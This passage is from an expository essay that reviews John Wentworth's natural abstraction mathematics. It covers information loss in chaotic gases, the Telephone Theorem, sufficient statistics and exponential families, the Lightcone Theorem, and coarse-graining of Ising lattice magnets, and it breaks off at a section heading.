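Every further collision multiplies the error by the same factor. For balls 3 cm in radius and 60 cm apart, the factor is 10, so an initial error of a millionth of a radian reaches about one radian after six collisions. At that point the approximation fails and the direction can no longer be predicted.

A collision moves energy from one ball to another without changing the total energy, so if we know the total to two digits at the start, we still know it to two digits a thousand collisions later.

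Information is lost even though the billiards are reversible. The exact positions and velocities at one moment determine those at any earlier moment, and no two states ever merge as 0.1 and 0.6 do. Wentworth's explanation is that the dynamics mix the leading digits of each position with digits far beyond what anyone has measured. We keep plenty of information about the leading and unmeasured digits together, but almost none about either alone. Similarly, if someone flips two coins in secret and reports only that they match, we have one bit of information about the pair and none about either coin alone.

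A commenter on the primer describes this geometrically. We initially know that the system lies in a compact blob in the space of all possible positions and velocities. Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics implies that the blob's volume never changes, but the motion stretches it into ever finer threads that run through the whole space. We could still say that the system lies on one of the threads, but with instruments of limited resolution this rules out almost nothing.

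So an isolated, exactly reversible gas would retain all the information about its initial state, however chaotic it was. Information is strictly lost only if noise enters from outside the model. Because the gas is chaotic, a tiny amount of noise is enough, and Wentworth points to quantum uncertainty as a source, which the collisions quickly amplify.

In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, Wentworth argues that this fragility is normal for functions with many inputs. His example is a function that takes a million bits and returns one bit, with each output chosen by a coin flip. Suppose we know the function and all but 50 of the input bits, which is 99.995% of the input. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to fill in the missing bits, and very nearly half of them give the output 1. The proportion typically differs from one half by about 2⁻²⁶, so the known bits give us only about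 2⁻⁵⁰ bits of information about the output.

A majority vote over the same million bits is much more robust. If the bits are random, in about 96% of cases the 50 missing ones cannot change the result. But almost all functions resemble the random one. Wentworth thinks the conserved quantities of a gas are among the rare exceptions. He does not yet have a general way to find the insensitive quantities in a given function, and lists this as the problem to solve.

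### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the whole physical world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The words usually arrive scrambled, although the length of the message may get through. Let M₀ be the state of some region and let M₁, M₂, M₃, … be nested Markov blankets around it, so that each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. Around a hot toaster, the layers could be successive shells of air. For a gas, each layer can be a snapshot of all the molecules at a later moment.

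The argument has four steps.

1. The information about M₀ can only fall from one layer to the next: I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).
2. Mutual information is never negative, and a falling sequence with a floor has a limit. If the information is finite to begin with, it therefore levels off, at zero or at some positive amount.
3. It follows that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. This loss equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), which is how much Mₙ would still add about M₀ for someone who already knew Mₙ₊₁.
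4. Suppose that the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then Mₙ adds nothing for someone who knows Mₙ₊₁. Mₙ₊₁ also adds nothing for someone who knows Mₙ, because of the chain. For any states m and m′ of the two layers that can occur together, we get

P(M₀ | Mₙ = m) = P(M₀ | Mₙ = m, Mₙ₊₁ = m′) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁ = m′).

Write fₙ(m) for the first of these, the probabilities of the various initial states given that layer n is in state m. The equation then becomes

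fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), with probability 1.

This is a deterministic constraint, a quantity that always has the same value whichever of the two layers we calculate it from. It also contains all the information the layer has about M₀. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023) proves, for variables with finitely many values, that a step loses no information about M₀ if and only if a deterministic constraint carries all of that information.

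Suppose the message is two random bits. Each player passes on the first bit perfectly but has a 10% chance of flipping the second. The first player's version carries 1.53 bits of information about the original message, the fifth player's 1.08, and the twentieth player's 1.0001. In the limit, only the first bit is left, and it is the same for every player. If the players after the first also copied the second bit perfectly, 1.53 bits would survive forever, even though the first whisper was noisy. "Perfectly conserved" therefore refers to the later steps, and what survives can be an uncertain estimate of the original.

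Wentworth found the fourth step first but dropped it, because he wanted a result about noisy systems and it seemed to apply only to exact relationships. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested blankets, he realised that the information has to level off, so even a noisy system approaches the condition he had put aside.

In many systems the losses keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the fourth step never applies exactly. The estimates fₙ(Mₙ) still converge, by a standard theorem, because they form a reverse martingale.

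Wentworth values this approach mainly because it makes computation easier. We look for two functions that agree on neighbouring layers instead of summing over all the states in between. This means solving equations, which is hard in general but usually much easier than computing the sum. The two functions also serve as the stored summary, so the approach works best when they are simple. The fₙ in the proof is a full probability distribution over the initial states, and writing it down would bring back the table we wanted to avoid.

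### What survives in the gas

In this example, the layers are snapshots of a gas in a closed, insulated box. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and each needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. Wentworth lists three quantities that are the same in every snapshot: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Temperature, density and pressure contain the same information in another form. Total momentum does not belong on the list because it changes whenever a molecule bounces off a wall.

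Each of these constraints is easy to check, since we only have to look at one collision. Showing that there are no others is much harder. The theorem implies that whatever survives is conserved, but we can't use it to list what is conserved in a particular system. Wentworth accepts this and says that if we found another constraint on the molecules, we might want to add it to the list.

The three numbers remain useful when someone interferes with the gas. The primer's example is ten balls bouncing around a table. We add ten more at rest, then slowly shrink the table to half its area. To predict the final average energy, we need to know how many balls we added and how far we moved the walls, but not where any particular ball was. If the first ten have an average energy e, adding ten at rest halves the average to e/2. In a two-dimensional gas, slowly halving the area doubles the energy, because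 the balls gain speed when they bounce off an advancing wall. The average therefore returns to e. This is a rough estimate for twenty balls but very accurate for 10²² molecules.

Wentworth also describes a case where the method fails to give a precise answer. Suppose a small pressure pad on the table releases many extra balls if anything hits it. The final energy then depends on whether some ball hits the pad, which depends on fine details of the initial state. We can still calculate the probability of a hit from the conserved quantities. For such cases, he makes the weaker claim that if we have even a little uncertainty about the initial state, we can't improve on that probability.

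In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), Nate Soares, who worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why this matters for the hypothesis by asking how well anyone could predict the velocity of molecule number 57 after a long time. Someone who understands the physics can give the standard bell-shaped spread of velocities, whose width depends on the average energy. A far more intelligent reasoner would have to give the same answer unless it could measure and simulate the whole gas almost perfectly, because no other variable short of that would improve the prediction. If human concepts such as trees and windows were like energy in this respect, any capable mind would have a reason to use them. Soares calls this a wild hope, and most of his criticism is about how far Wentworth's theorems support it.

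### Copies of a piece of string

Information can survive even if neighbouring layers never share a constraint that holds exactly, a complication Wentworth calls the "big loophole". In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ.

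Compare this first with a single chain, in which each string is the pattern for just one new string. The errors add up, so after n copies the noise has variance nσ². Suppose that before measuring anything, we know the original length only to within a standard deviation of 3σ. For Gaussian errors, the last string then carries

½ ln(1 + 9σ²/nσ²) = ½ ln(1 + 9/n) nats

about the original. This goes to zero as n grows.

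In the doubling version, layer n contains 2ⁿ strings, and the best summary of them is their average length. The new errors in that layer are independent, so their average has a variance of only σ²/2ⁿ. The errors of all the layers together come to

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ². However many layers there are, the average is at least as good as one direct measurement of the original string.

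| Rounds of copying | Single chain | Doubling tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 nats | 1.47 nats |
| 10 | 0.32 nats | 1.15 nats |
| 100 | 0.04 nats | 1.15 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.004 nats | 1.15 nats |

After 100 rounds of the chain, our best guess of the original length is typically off by 2.9σ, hardly better than the 3σ we started with. In the tree it is off by 0.95σ.

The average carries the information. The averages of two neighbouring layers are never exactly equal, but the difference between them shrinks to about a thousandth of σ by the twentieth layer. In the string example, the constraint is violated every time, and only the size of the violation shrinks. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) warn in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their review, that it is easy to misread the theorem as saying that violations become rarer. Wentworth explains in his original post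 that they become smaller, but in his progress report he leaves this out and describes the quantities as exactly equal.

He suspects that every constraint which holds only in the limit is an average of many independent errors, as it is here. Taken literally, this is too broad. If the copyist in a single chain becomes more careful, so that the error variance halves with every copy, the total noise is again at most σ² and the information survives without any averaging. The conjecture is more plausible for systems in which every step is equally noisy, which is probably the case he has in mind.

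The tree also needs an ever-growing number of strings, more than a billion by the thirtieth layer. Suppose instead that every layer has a fixed number of strings, say 100, each cut to match the average of the layer before. The variance of the noise in the average then grows by σ²/100 per layer, so the information still fades as it does in the single chain, but 100 times more slowly.

### Is the theorem a tautology?

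Lang posted what he called an uncharitable summary of the theorem. In it, anyone who wants to infer M₀ from Mₙ only needs to keep the probabilities of M₀ given Mₙ, and in the long run these probabilities stop changing. He regards the first part as a tautology. The second amounts to saying that a finite stock of information can't keep shrinking by a fixed amount. He adds that he still found the result interesting and its proof nontrivial.

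This seems a fair description of the mathematics. Lang suspects that Wentworth wants to replace the probabilities with something more tangible, such as temperature or the length of a message, and says he has no idea how to find such quantities in general. Physicists found them for the gas long ago. The theorem explains why those quantities were the right ones to keep and suggests where to look in other systems, but that search still has to be done.

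Lang's other objection is that the inference runs in the wrong direction. In the theorem, M₀ stays fixed while the layer we observe moves further away, so fₙ is a summary of the distant layer used to infer the nearby region. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs a summary of the nearby region that helps predict many distant things.

We can close this gap along a single chain. Let gₙ(M₀) be the probability distribution over states of layer n, given M₀. This is the smallest summary of M₀ that keeps all its information about that layer. We can compute gₙ₊₁ from gₙ by applying the transition probabilities from layer n to layer n+1, so a summary that is sufficient for one layer is sufficient for every later layer.

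But the summary may not get any smaller with distance. Suppose M₀ consists of a million random bits, each with a 10% chance of flipping at every layer. An exact summary has to keep all million bits at any distance, even though after 50 layers they carry less than a thousandth of a bit of information about M₀ in total. The repair also covers only one chain of nested blankets. Many such chains can be drawn around an object, and each may conserve something different, as in Filan's house with its antennas. Whether the features for all these chains can be compressed together is one of Wentworth's open questions.

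### Finite distances

Soares found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". He objected that the Telephone Theorem applies only to the infinite case, and that its conclusion is not the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. He would have been more convinced if Wentworth could connect his conserved quantities to trees and windows in a messy, finite world.

The proof does contain a result for finite chains. If a chain starts with 10 bits of information, at most 1,000 steps can each lose more than a hundredth of a bit, so in a chain of 100,000 layers, at least 99% of the steps must lose no more than that. But small losses add up. The single chain loses only 0.0004 nats between the 100th and 101st strings, yet it eventually loses everything. Near-conservation between neighbours is therefore weak evidence that information will last, and Soares's complaint holds for the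 most important part of the theorem.

Chan and colleagues make a related criticism, that the interesting summaries exist at finite distances and not in the limit. A gear's rotation speed, for example, matters to someone standing nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. Similarly, which quantities count as conserved in a gas depends on how long we wait. A bottle of warm air keeps its energy almost unchanged for a few seconds, but by the next day it has reached room temperature, and only the volume and the number of molecules still carry information about its initial state.

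The appendix suggests looking for plateaus, stretches over which the information hardly falls. It sketches an unpublished result of Wentworth's that doesn't require a chain. We start with many variables and a target Y, and repeatedly remove the variable whose removal loses the most information about Y. If Y has an entropy of 8 bits and there are 1,000 variables, the average loss per removal is at most 0.008 bits. So at some stage, removing any one of the remaining variables loses no more than that, because the others already contain nearly everything it reveals about Y. The hypothesis is that interesting abstractions are found at such stages. But a plateau is only interesting if a good deal of information remains on it, since removing variables also loses nothing once the information has run out.

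Wentworth replied to Soares that their discussions had taken place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied. He said he had definitely underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

### Conserved does not mean small

Suppose every player in the game of Telephone copies a million-bit message without error. All the conditions of the theorem hold. The mutual information is a million bits at every layer, the deterministic constraint is that the whole message stays the same, and the summary is as long as the message.

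Chan and colleagues stress this point because readers often take the theorem as an argument for short summaries. Wentworth had too, writing that the theorem implies distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. Chan and colleagues reply that the theorem implies nothing about the summary's size, at any finite distance or in the limit. Wentworth accepted the criticism. He had treated deterministic constraints as more or less low-dimensional in practice because of intuitions from physics, and he agreed that this is arguably not true in general.

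Large conserved messages are not rare. Human cells copy a genome of three billion letters with roughly one mistake per billion letters, so most of the sequence passes from one generation to the next. Light from a distant galaxy crosses almost empty space with its direction and colour nearly intact, so a telescope can recover a detailed image.

A gas can have many conserved quantities. Imagine identical billiard balls moving along a narrow, frictionless tube, where they can only collide head-on. When two balls collide, they exchange velocities, and when a ball hits the end of the tube, it reverses direction without changing speed. The list of speeds therefore never changes, so a tube with N balls has N conserved quantities, half as many as the 2N numbers that describe its state. On an open table, glancing collisions redistribute the speeds, and of these N quantities only the total energy is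 still conserved. The Telephone Theorem applies to both the tube and the table, so the short summary of an ordinary gas must come from the way its molecules collide.

The values of a few conserved quantities do not by themselves determine how the individual molecules are distributed. In statistical mechanics, the distribution for the gas belongs to an exponential family with energy as a feature, and Wentworth suspected that conserved quantities also serve as features in other systems.

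## Repeated measurements: which distributions allow a summary of fixed size

The total energy of a gas is a sum with one term for each molecule. Such sums also appear in a simpler statistical problem, in which someone measures the same unknown quantity repeatedly. With some kinds of random error, a few running totals can replace the whole list of measurements, however long it grows, while with others no exact summary is shorter than the list. A theorem from the 1930s distinguishes the two cases, and Wentworth hoped to use it to find the form of the distributions that connect distant regions.

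### Two lists with the same totals

Suppose that the measurements x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The logarithm of the probability density of the whole list is

−Σxᵢ²/2σ² + μΣxᵢ/σ² − nμ²/2σ² − n ln(σ√(2π)).

The measurements enter only through Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ². Someone who keeps n and these two totals can therefore work out the same probabilities for μ and σ as someone who keeps every measurement. A summary with this property is a *sufficient statistic*. Formally, G(X) is sufficient for an unknown parameter θ if P(θ | X) = P(θ | G(X)), whatever we believed about θ beforehand. The lists 1, 5, 6 and 2, 3, 7 both have the sum 12 and the sum of squares 62, so they provide the same evidence about μ and σ.

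Suppose a lighthouse one kilometre off a straight coast sends out flashes in random directions. We record where the flashes hit the coast and want to find θ, the point on the coast nearest the lighthouse. The position x of a hit follows a Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)). Its tails are much heavier than those of a normal distribution, because a flash almost parallel to the coast lands many kilometres away. The average of a thousand hits estimates θ no better than a single hit does.

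Here the two lists favour different values of θ. If θ = 5.5 and θ = 2.5 were equally probable before the hits were recorded, hits at 1, 5 and 6 make 5.5 about 9.4 times as probable as 2.5. Hits at 2, 3 and 7 favour 2.5 by the same factor.

In fact no two lists of hits are equivalent unless they contain the same numbers in a different order. Two lists x and y are the same evidence if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every θ, a test that the lecture notes *Sufficient Principle, Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (2020) use to identify sufficient statistics. For the lighthouse, this ratio is

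Πᵢ(1 + (yᵢ − θ)²) / Πᵢ(1 + (xᵢ − θ)²).

Both products are polynomials in θ with leading term θ²ⁿ, so if their ratio is constant, they are identical and have the same roots. The roots of the denominator are xᵢ ± √−1, which give every xᵢ. The shortest exact summary is therefore the sorted list of measurements.

An approximate summary can be much shorter. For a long list, the median alone locates θ about as precisely as the best possible method would with 81% as many hits. The totals for the normal distribution are an exact summary only if the errors are normal, and someone who kept only the totals cannot check this.

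### The theorem and its proof

An *exponential family* is a set of distributions, one for each value of θ, with the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) is a list of features of the measurement and f(θ) is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and Z(θ) makes the total probability one. For the normal distribution, the features are x and x², with weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). For a coin of unknown bias, the only feature is whether the flip came up heads.

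With n independent measurements the exponents add, so Σg(xᵢ) is a sufficient statistic. Its dimension stays constant as n increases (lecture notes, *Exponential families*, 2003).

The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem is the converse. Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman published versions of it independently in 1935 and 1936. Suppose the measurements are independent and have the same distribution, the set of possible values does not depend on θ, and the densities and the summary are smooth. If a sufficient statistic has a dimension that stays fixed as n grows, the distributions form an exponential family.

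Wentworth's *The Additive Summary Equation* gives a proof based on the rank of a table. Choose a reference value θ₀ and write ℓ(x, θ) = ln P(x | θ) − ln P(x | θ₀). By Bayes' rule, the list affects our beliefs about θ only through the sums S(θ) = Σℓ(xᵢ, θ). If D numbers are sufficient, they must determine S(θ) for every θ.

1. Make a table with a row for each of many values of θ and a column for each measurement. Each entry is the rate at which S(θ) changes as that measurement changes. Since every S(θ) depends on the data through the same D numbers, the rank of the table is at most D.
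2. Find a list of measurements for which the rank is as high as it ever gets, and pick a set of columns, at most D of them, that spans all the others. If n is greater than D, at least one measurement is left over.
3. Change a leftover measurement. The chosen columns stay the same, because each column depends only on its own measurement. The changed column must still be a combination of them, or the rank would rise above its maximum.
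4. So for every possible x, the column is a combination of the same few columns. Integrating over x gives ℓ(x, θ) = f(θ) · g(x) + c(θ), which is the exponential form.

For the normal distribution, every column is a linear combination of the same two columns, however many measurements there are. For the lighthouse, each new hit can add a column that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, so the rank can reach n.

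This proof also covers a finite list of more than D measurements, whereas the original theorem concerned what happens as the list grows without limit.

### Moving edges and interleaved digits

If gas molecules are spread evenly along a tube, from a fixed wall at 0 to a piston at an unknown position θ, the probability density of n measured positions is 1/θⁿ when θ is at least as large as the largest of them, and zero otherwise. The largest position is therefore a sufficient statistic for θ, and we can update it with each new measurement by keeping the larger of the current maximum and the new position.

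Yet the uniform distributions on 0 to θ are not an exponential family. In an exponential family, the possible values of x are the same for every θ, because an exponential is never zero. Here they depend on θ. The proof fails at the start, because ln P(x | θ) is infinite for any x beyond the piston.

A commenter on Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* noticed that he had left out the condition that the distribution's range be fixed. Wentworth's progress report also lists the uniform distribution as an exponential family, which is correct only if its range is fixed. The omission matters in physics because the volume of the box was one of the three quantities that survived in the gas example.

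Another commenter asked why dimension matters, given that a single real number can encode any list of real numbers. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.1234… and 0.5678… gives 0.15263748…, from which we can recover both numbers exactly. A thousand measurements would fit into one number in the same way, so every distribution would have a one-dimensional sufficient statistic.

Wentworth replied that he had assumed the functions were differentiable, which rules out interleaving digits. If the first number rises from 0.4999 to 0.5000, the interleaved number jumps from about 0.46 to 0.55. Interleaving would also save no storage, since a thousand three-digit measurements become one 3,000-digit number, while their sum has at most six digits.

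*Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families* (Denny, 1972) gives a version of the theorem that does not rely on counting dimensions. It applies to measurements with a countable set of possible values, each with positive probability for every θ. If the distributions are not an exponential family, there is an infinite set of values such that, when every measurement falls in it, any sufficient statistic determines the whole list of measurements apart from its order. Interleaving does not avoid this result, because it also keeps the whole list.

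The densities also have to be smooth. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Pitman and Koopman assumed that the densities were differentiable in both x and θ. The weaker Lipschitz condition limits how steep a density can be but allows corners. Denny's *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics* (1969) showed that under this condition a continuous summary can discard part of the sorted list even outside the exponential families.

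### From a list to a network

The patches of a chair are neither independent nor alike, so the original theorem does not apply to them. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* relaxes both requirements.

Wentworth first keeps the measurements independent but allows each to have its own distribution, as when scientists estimate a physical constant from many different experiments. The first three steps of the proof still hold for the leftover measurements. But the measurements behind the chosen columns now have their own functions, which the argument does not restrict. These measurements, of which there are at most D, become *exceptions* that may depend on θ in any way.

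For example, suppose we have a thousand normal measurements of θ with known error and one lighthouse flash. The sum of the normal measurements and the position of the flash are together sufficient, so D = 2 and the flash is an exception. The original theorem has no exceptions because it assumes that all the measurements have the same distribution. Any exception could then change places with a leftover measurement, so it would also have to follow the exponential form.

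The summary may also grow. A reader asked about summaries whose size increases as the logarithm of n, and Wentworth replied that the theorem applies whenever the summary has fewer dimensions than the data. In his example of measuring a car's wheels, axles, gears and engine, a measurement occasionally gives a new kind of information and adds a component to the summary, but this happens less and less often.

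The most general version covers a Bayesian network with parameter θ, in which each variable depends on θ and on a few parents. S(θ) is still a sum, but each term now involves a variable and its parents. Keeping the chosen columns fixed also requires fixing their variables' neighbours, so exceptions come in clusters. If every Markov blanket contains at most k variables, Wentworth's bound on the number of exceptions is k²D. In a circuit of logic gates with two inputs and two outputs each, k is 6 and the bound is 36D.

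The bound is weaker for solid objects. Suppose the patches of a chair form a grid in which each patch has three parents and three children. The three children have six other parents in total, so k = 12. With a three-number summary, up to 432 patches could be exceptions, which is nearly half of a 1,000-patch chair but less than 0.05% of a chair with a million patches. If one variable is directly linked to most of the others, the theorem may rule out almost nothing.

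Wentworth expects the result to hold approximately, so that an approximate summary implies an approximately exponential form. The lighthouse example only partly supports this. Near a reference point θ₀, ℓ(x, θ) is roughly (θ − θ₀) × 2(x − θ₀)/(1 + (x − θ₀)²) plus a term that doesn't depend on x, which is an exponential form with one feature. This approximation is accurate enough once many flashes have narrowed θ down to a short stretch of coast, but it fails if θ could still be anywhere.

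### What the exponential form would save

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth conjectured a form for abstractions in general. Let x be the detailed state of a system and s its high-level summary. Apart from a limited number of exceptions,

P(x | s) = P(x | s₀) exp(λ(s) · Σⱼ fⱼ(x)) / Z(s),

where s₀ is a fixed reference value and each feature fⱼ depends on only a few neighbouring variables. He supposed that the reference distribution P(x | s₀) carries no information over long distances, so the exponential factor accounts for all of it. The conserved quantities of the Telephone Theorem would then be partial sums of the features.

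A gas in which molecules interact only by colliding fits this pattern. The feature fⱼ is the kinetic energy of molecule j, and the reference is the distribution for the gas at some temperature T₀. The single number λ = 1/kT₀ − 1/kT, where k is now Boltzmann's constant, adjusts the whole distribution to a new temperature T.

In the chair example, there are a million patches, each with ten states and three parents. If s has three components with ten levels each, it can take 1,000 values. A full table would then need 10³ × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, while a separate Bayesian network for each value of s would need only 1,000 × 10⁶ × 10⁴, or ten trillion.

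With the exponential form, we store one reference network of ten billion numbers and three feature tables of the same size. The weights and the values of Z(s) add a few thousand more. If the 432 possible exceptions need a separate table for each value of s, they add 4.3 billion. The total is then about 44 billion, less than 1/200 of the ten trillion.

So nearly all of the saving comes from the sparse network, and the exponential form contributes a further factor of about 200. In a chair of 1,000 patches, the exceptions could use up more than half of that gain. The 1,000 values of Z(s) that the form requires are easy to store but may be hard to calculate, because in general each one is a sum over every arrangement of the patches.

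### Why the theorem does not yet apply to distant regions

Wentworth's progress report offers rough arguments for this general form under extra assumptions, but no general proof. The generalised theorem does have a formal proof, which Leon Lang wrote for *Natural Abstractions*. There, he, Chan and Jenner note that it also covers Markov random fields, which are networks whose links have no direction, and that some regularity conditions still need clarifying.

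The theorem is hard to apply because it starts from a parameter θ and assumes that the variables form a sparse network once θ is known. A chair, for example, comes with no such parameter. Wentworth wanted to use the redundant information, meaning whatever survives repeated resampling, as the summary. This works only if the redundant information is low-dimensional and the relevant conditional distribution factors over a sparse network.

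The second requirement can fail in a gas. Even if the molecules' energies start out independent, they become dependent once we know the exact total, because the total and all the energies but one determine the last. This links every molecule to every other. Physicists usually avoid the problem by fixing the expected total energy instead of the exact total, which makes almost no difference to any small part of a large gas.

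The *maximum-entropy argument* is a second way to derive exponential families. Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Many distributions have this average. If we choose the one with the greatest entropy, to avoid assuming anything else, the probability of rolling k is proportional to exp(λk), with λ about 0.37. This probability rises from 5% for a one to 35% for a six. In the same way, fixing the averages of several features gives an exponential family with those features.

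In May 2022, Wentworth collected heuristic arguments that abstractions lead to distributions of this kind. He told a commenter that this would greatly reduce the range of distributions one has to represent, because features and their weights could replace whole distributions.

But the calculation gives the right answer only if the chosen features include everything that matters. If the billiard balls in the narrow tube all start at the same speed, they keep it forever. Maximising entropy given only the average energy would instead predict a bell-shaped spread of velocities. To justify the maximum-entropy form for a physical system, we first have to show that no other conserved quantity affects the prediction.

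Later in 2022 Wentworth said he had a proof connecting the generalised theorem to redundant information. According to *Natural Abstractions*, he then found the proof was wrong and gave an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. The appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, calls the theorem's relevance to natural abstractions unclear and suggests that readers give it lower priority.

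### Independence at a finite distance

Two months after that review, Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) supplied part of what was missing. It applies resampling to a network that starts in a random state X⁰. Each step may redraw several variables at once, as long as no two are neighbours, and each new value depends only on the variable's neighbours. After T steps the network is in a state Xᵀ, which has the same overall distribution as X⁰. The theorem is that, given X⁰, any sets of variables in Xᵀ at least 2T links apart are exactly independent.

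A random draw can influence only its neighbours at the next step, their neighbours at the step after, and so on. After ten steps, its effects have spread fewer than ten links, so no draw can affect two variables twenty links apart. Those variables are therefore independent once we know the starting state. Wentworth had expected such a result to hold only approximately, for large T.

This gives exact independence at a finite distance, which the Telephone Theorem did not. However, X⁰ is as large as the system itself. A commenter objected that the theorem only lets us ignore information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth agreed that the result looks obvious in hindsight, but replied that resampling also destroys much of the information in X⁰. He next aimed to keep only the part of X⁰ that still affects Xᵀ, and he listed approximation and efficient representation as the main open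 problems.

Wentworth also sketched how to apply the generalised theorem to the network. If we divide the network into large blocks separated by gaps of 2T, the blocks are independent given X⁰, so X⁰ can serve as the parameter and the blocks as the measurements. If a summary with D dimensions exists, the distribution of the blocks has an exponential form, except for at most D blocks. He admits that this involves a lot of handwaving, since it ignores the variables in the gaps.

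On a square grid with T = 10, the gaps between blocks 200 variables wide contain 17% of the variables, and reducing this to 1% takes blocks nearly 4,000 wide. Large blocks also weaken the conclusion, because each feature is a function of a whole block, and a block 200 variables wide contains 40,000 variables. A lookup table for such a function would be far larger than the original table for the chair leg, so the form saves storage only if the features are also simple to compute.

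The generalised theorem restricts the form of any distribution that has a short summary, but it doesn't give the features for a particular system. Physicists have tried using neural networks to learn them from samples of lattice magnets.

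## Lattice magnets: coarse-graining learned by neural networks

Lattice magnets are a good test of whether a program can find summaries by itself, because physicists have known the right summaries of some of them for decades. The best-known lattice magnet is the Ising model, which is about a century old. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers now use it to understand systems from magnets to brains.

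### The Ising model

The model is a grid of atoms, each with a spin σ that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). Two neighbours that agree contribute −J to the energy, two that disagree contribute +J, and atoms further apart do not interact directly. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, an arrangement has probability

P(σ) = (1/Z) exp(K Σ σᵢσⱼ), with K = J/T,

where the sum runs over all neighbouring pairs and Z makes the total probability one. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the formula favours agreement. Since it is a product of one factor per pair, the spins just outside a region form its Markov blanket.

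Distant spins can be correlated. In a one-dimensional chain, the average product of two spins r steps apart is (tanh K)ʳ, which falls exponentially with r at every temperature above zero. A two-dimensional square grid has a critical temperature of about 2.27J. Above it, the correlation falls roughly as exp(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length. Below it, most spins point the same way, and the correlation that remains after we subtract the effect of this alignment also falls exponentially.

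The correlation length ξ grows without limit as the temperature approaches the critical value. Kim notes in *Can you trust your neural samplers?* that at the critical temperature the correlation falls only as a power law, r^(−1/4). If ξ is 10 steps, increasing the distance from 10 steps to 100 reduces the correlation by a factor of at least 8,000, compared with a factor of 1.8 at the critical temperature.

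### One bit at low temperature

Well below the critical temperature, a region's summary is a single bit, the direction in which most of its spins point. Given this direction, distant regions are almost independent. The summary is easy to compute and the same for every distant region.

It is less obvious that calculations still take little compute once we know the bit. The consensus depends on all the spins, so fixing it could link every spin to every other, as fixing the exact total energy did in the gas. *Conditional on Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* argues that the original grid of links is still approximately enough.

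At low temperature, the distribution of the total spin M = Σσᵢ has two peaks, one for mostly up and one for mostly down. With N spins, the distance between the peaks is proportional to N, while the width of each is proportional to √N. We multiply the original distribution over spin arrangements by exp(M/ν), choosing ν much larger than √N and much smaller than N. Within one peak this factor is nearly constant, so the relative probabilities of the arrangements there hardly change. The factor is far larger at the upward peak than at the downward one, so nearly all the probability moves to the upward peak.

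For a million spins we could take ν = 30,000. The factor exp(M/ν) then varies by about 3% across a peak of width 1,000, but by a factor of about 10²⁹ between the peaks if nearly all the spins are aligned. The resulting distribution closely matches the one we would get by learning that the consensus is up. Since exp(M/ν) is a product of one factor per spin, it adds no links to the grid. Physically, it corresponds to a weak magnetic field. It also has the exponential form that Wentworth conjectured for abstractions, with the spins as features and 1/ν as their weight.

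This is only a proof sketch, with no simulation and no definition of how good the approximation has to be. It also requires the peaks to be far apart relative to their widths. At the critical temperature, a correlation of r^(−1/4) makes the typical size of M grow as N^(15/16), and its spread grows at the same rate, so no suitable ν exists. A reader added that inferring the state of the whole grid from one small region requires measurements to rule out differences in temperature or magnetic field elsewhere.

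### The renormalization group

Near the critical temperature, physicists use the renormalization group, which repeats one step of coarse-graining many times. They divide the grid into blocks, replace each block with one new spin, and work out how the new spins interact. If P(σ′ | σ) is the rule for choosing the new spins, their distribution is

P(σ′) = Σ_σ P(σ′ | σ) P(σ),

and the logarithm of P(σ′) contains the new interactions.

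A chain shows how this works. Suppose we keep every second spin, a rule called decimation. A discarded spin has two neighbours, a and c. Summing over its two values gives 2 cosh 2K if a and c agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between a and c has the same effect if

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The new chain is therefore another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Starting from K = 1, successive steps reduce the coupling to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. After four steps, neighbouring spins, which were 16 sites apart in the original chain, are almost independent.

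On a square grid, a discarded spin has four neighbours. At the critical temperature, summing over it leaves a coupling of 0.137 between every pair of these neighbours, including opposite ones, and a coupling of −0.036 among all four. Each further step creates more kinds of interaction, so the coarse description soon becomes harder to use than the original. In the 1960s, Leo Kadanoff proposed replacing blocks of spins with single spins. The usual rule for a 2 × 2 block is a majority vote, which works much better than decimation here.

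The upward pass of the fast multipole method also builds the summary of a large region from those of its parts. That combination is exact because moments add, whereas the majority of block majorities can differ from the majority of all the spins. Suppose a region consists of nine blocks of nine spins, with five spins up in each of five blocks and none up in the other four. The majority of the block majorities is up, although only 25 of the 81 spins are up.

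### Training a network on the surroundings

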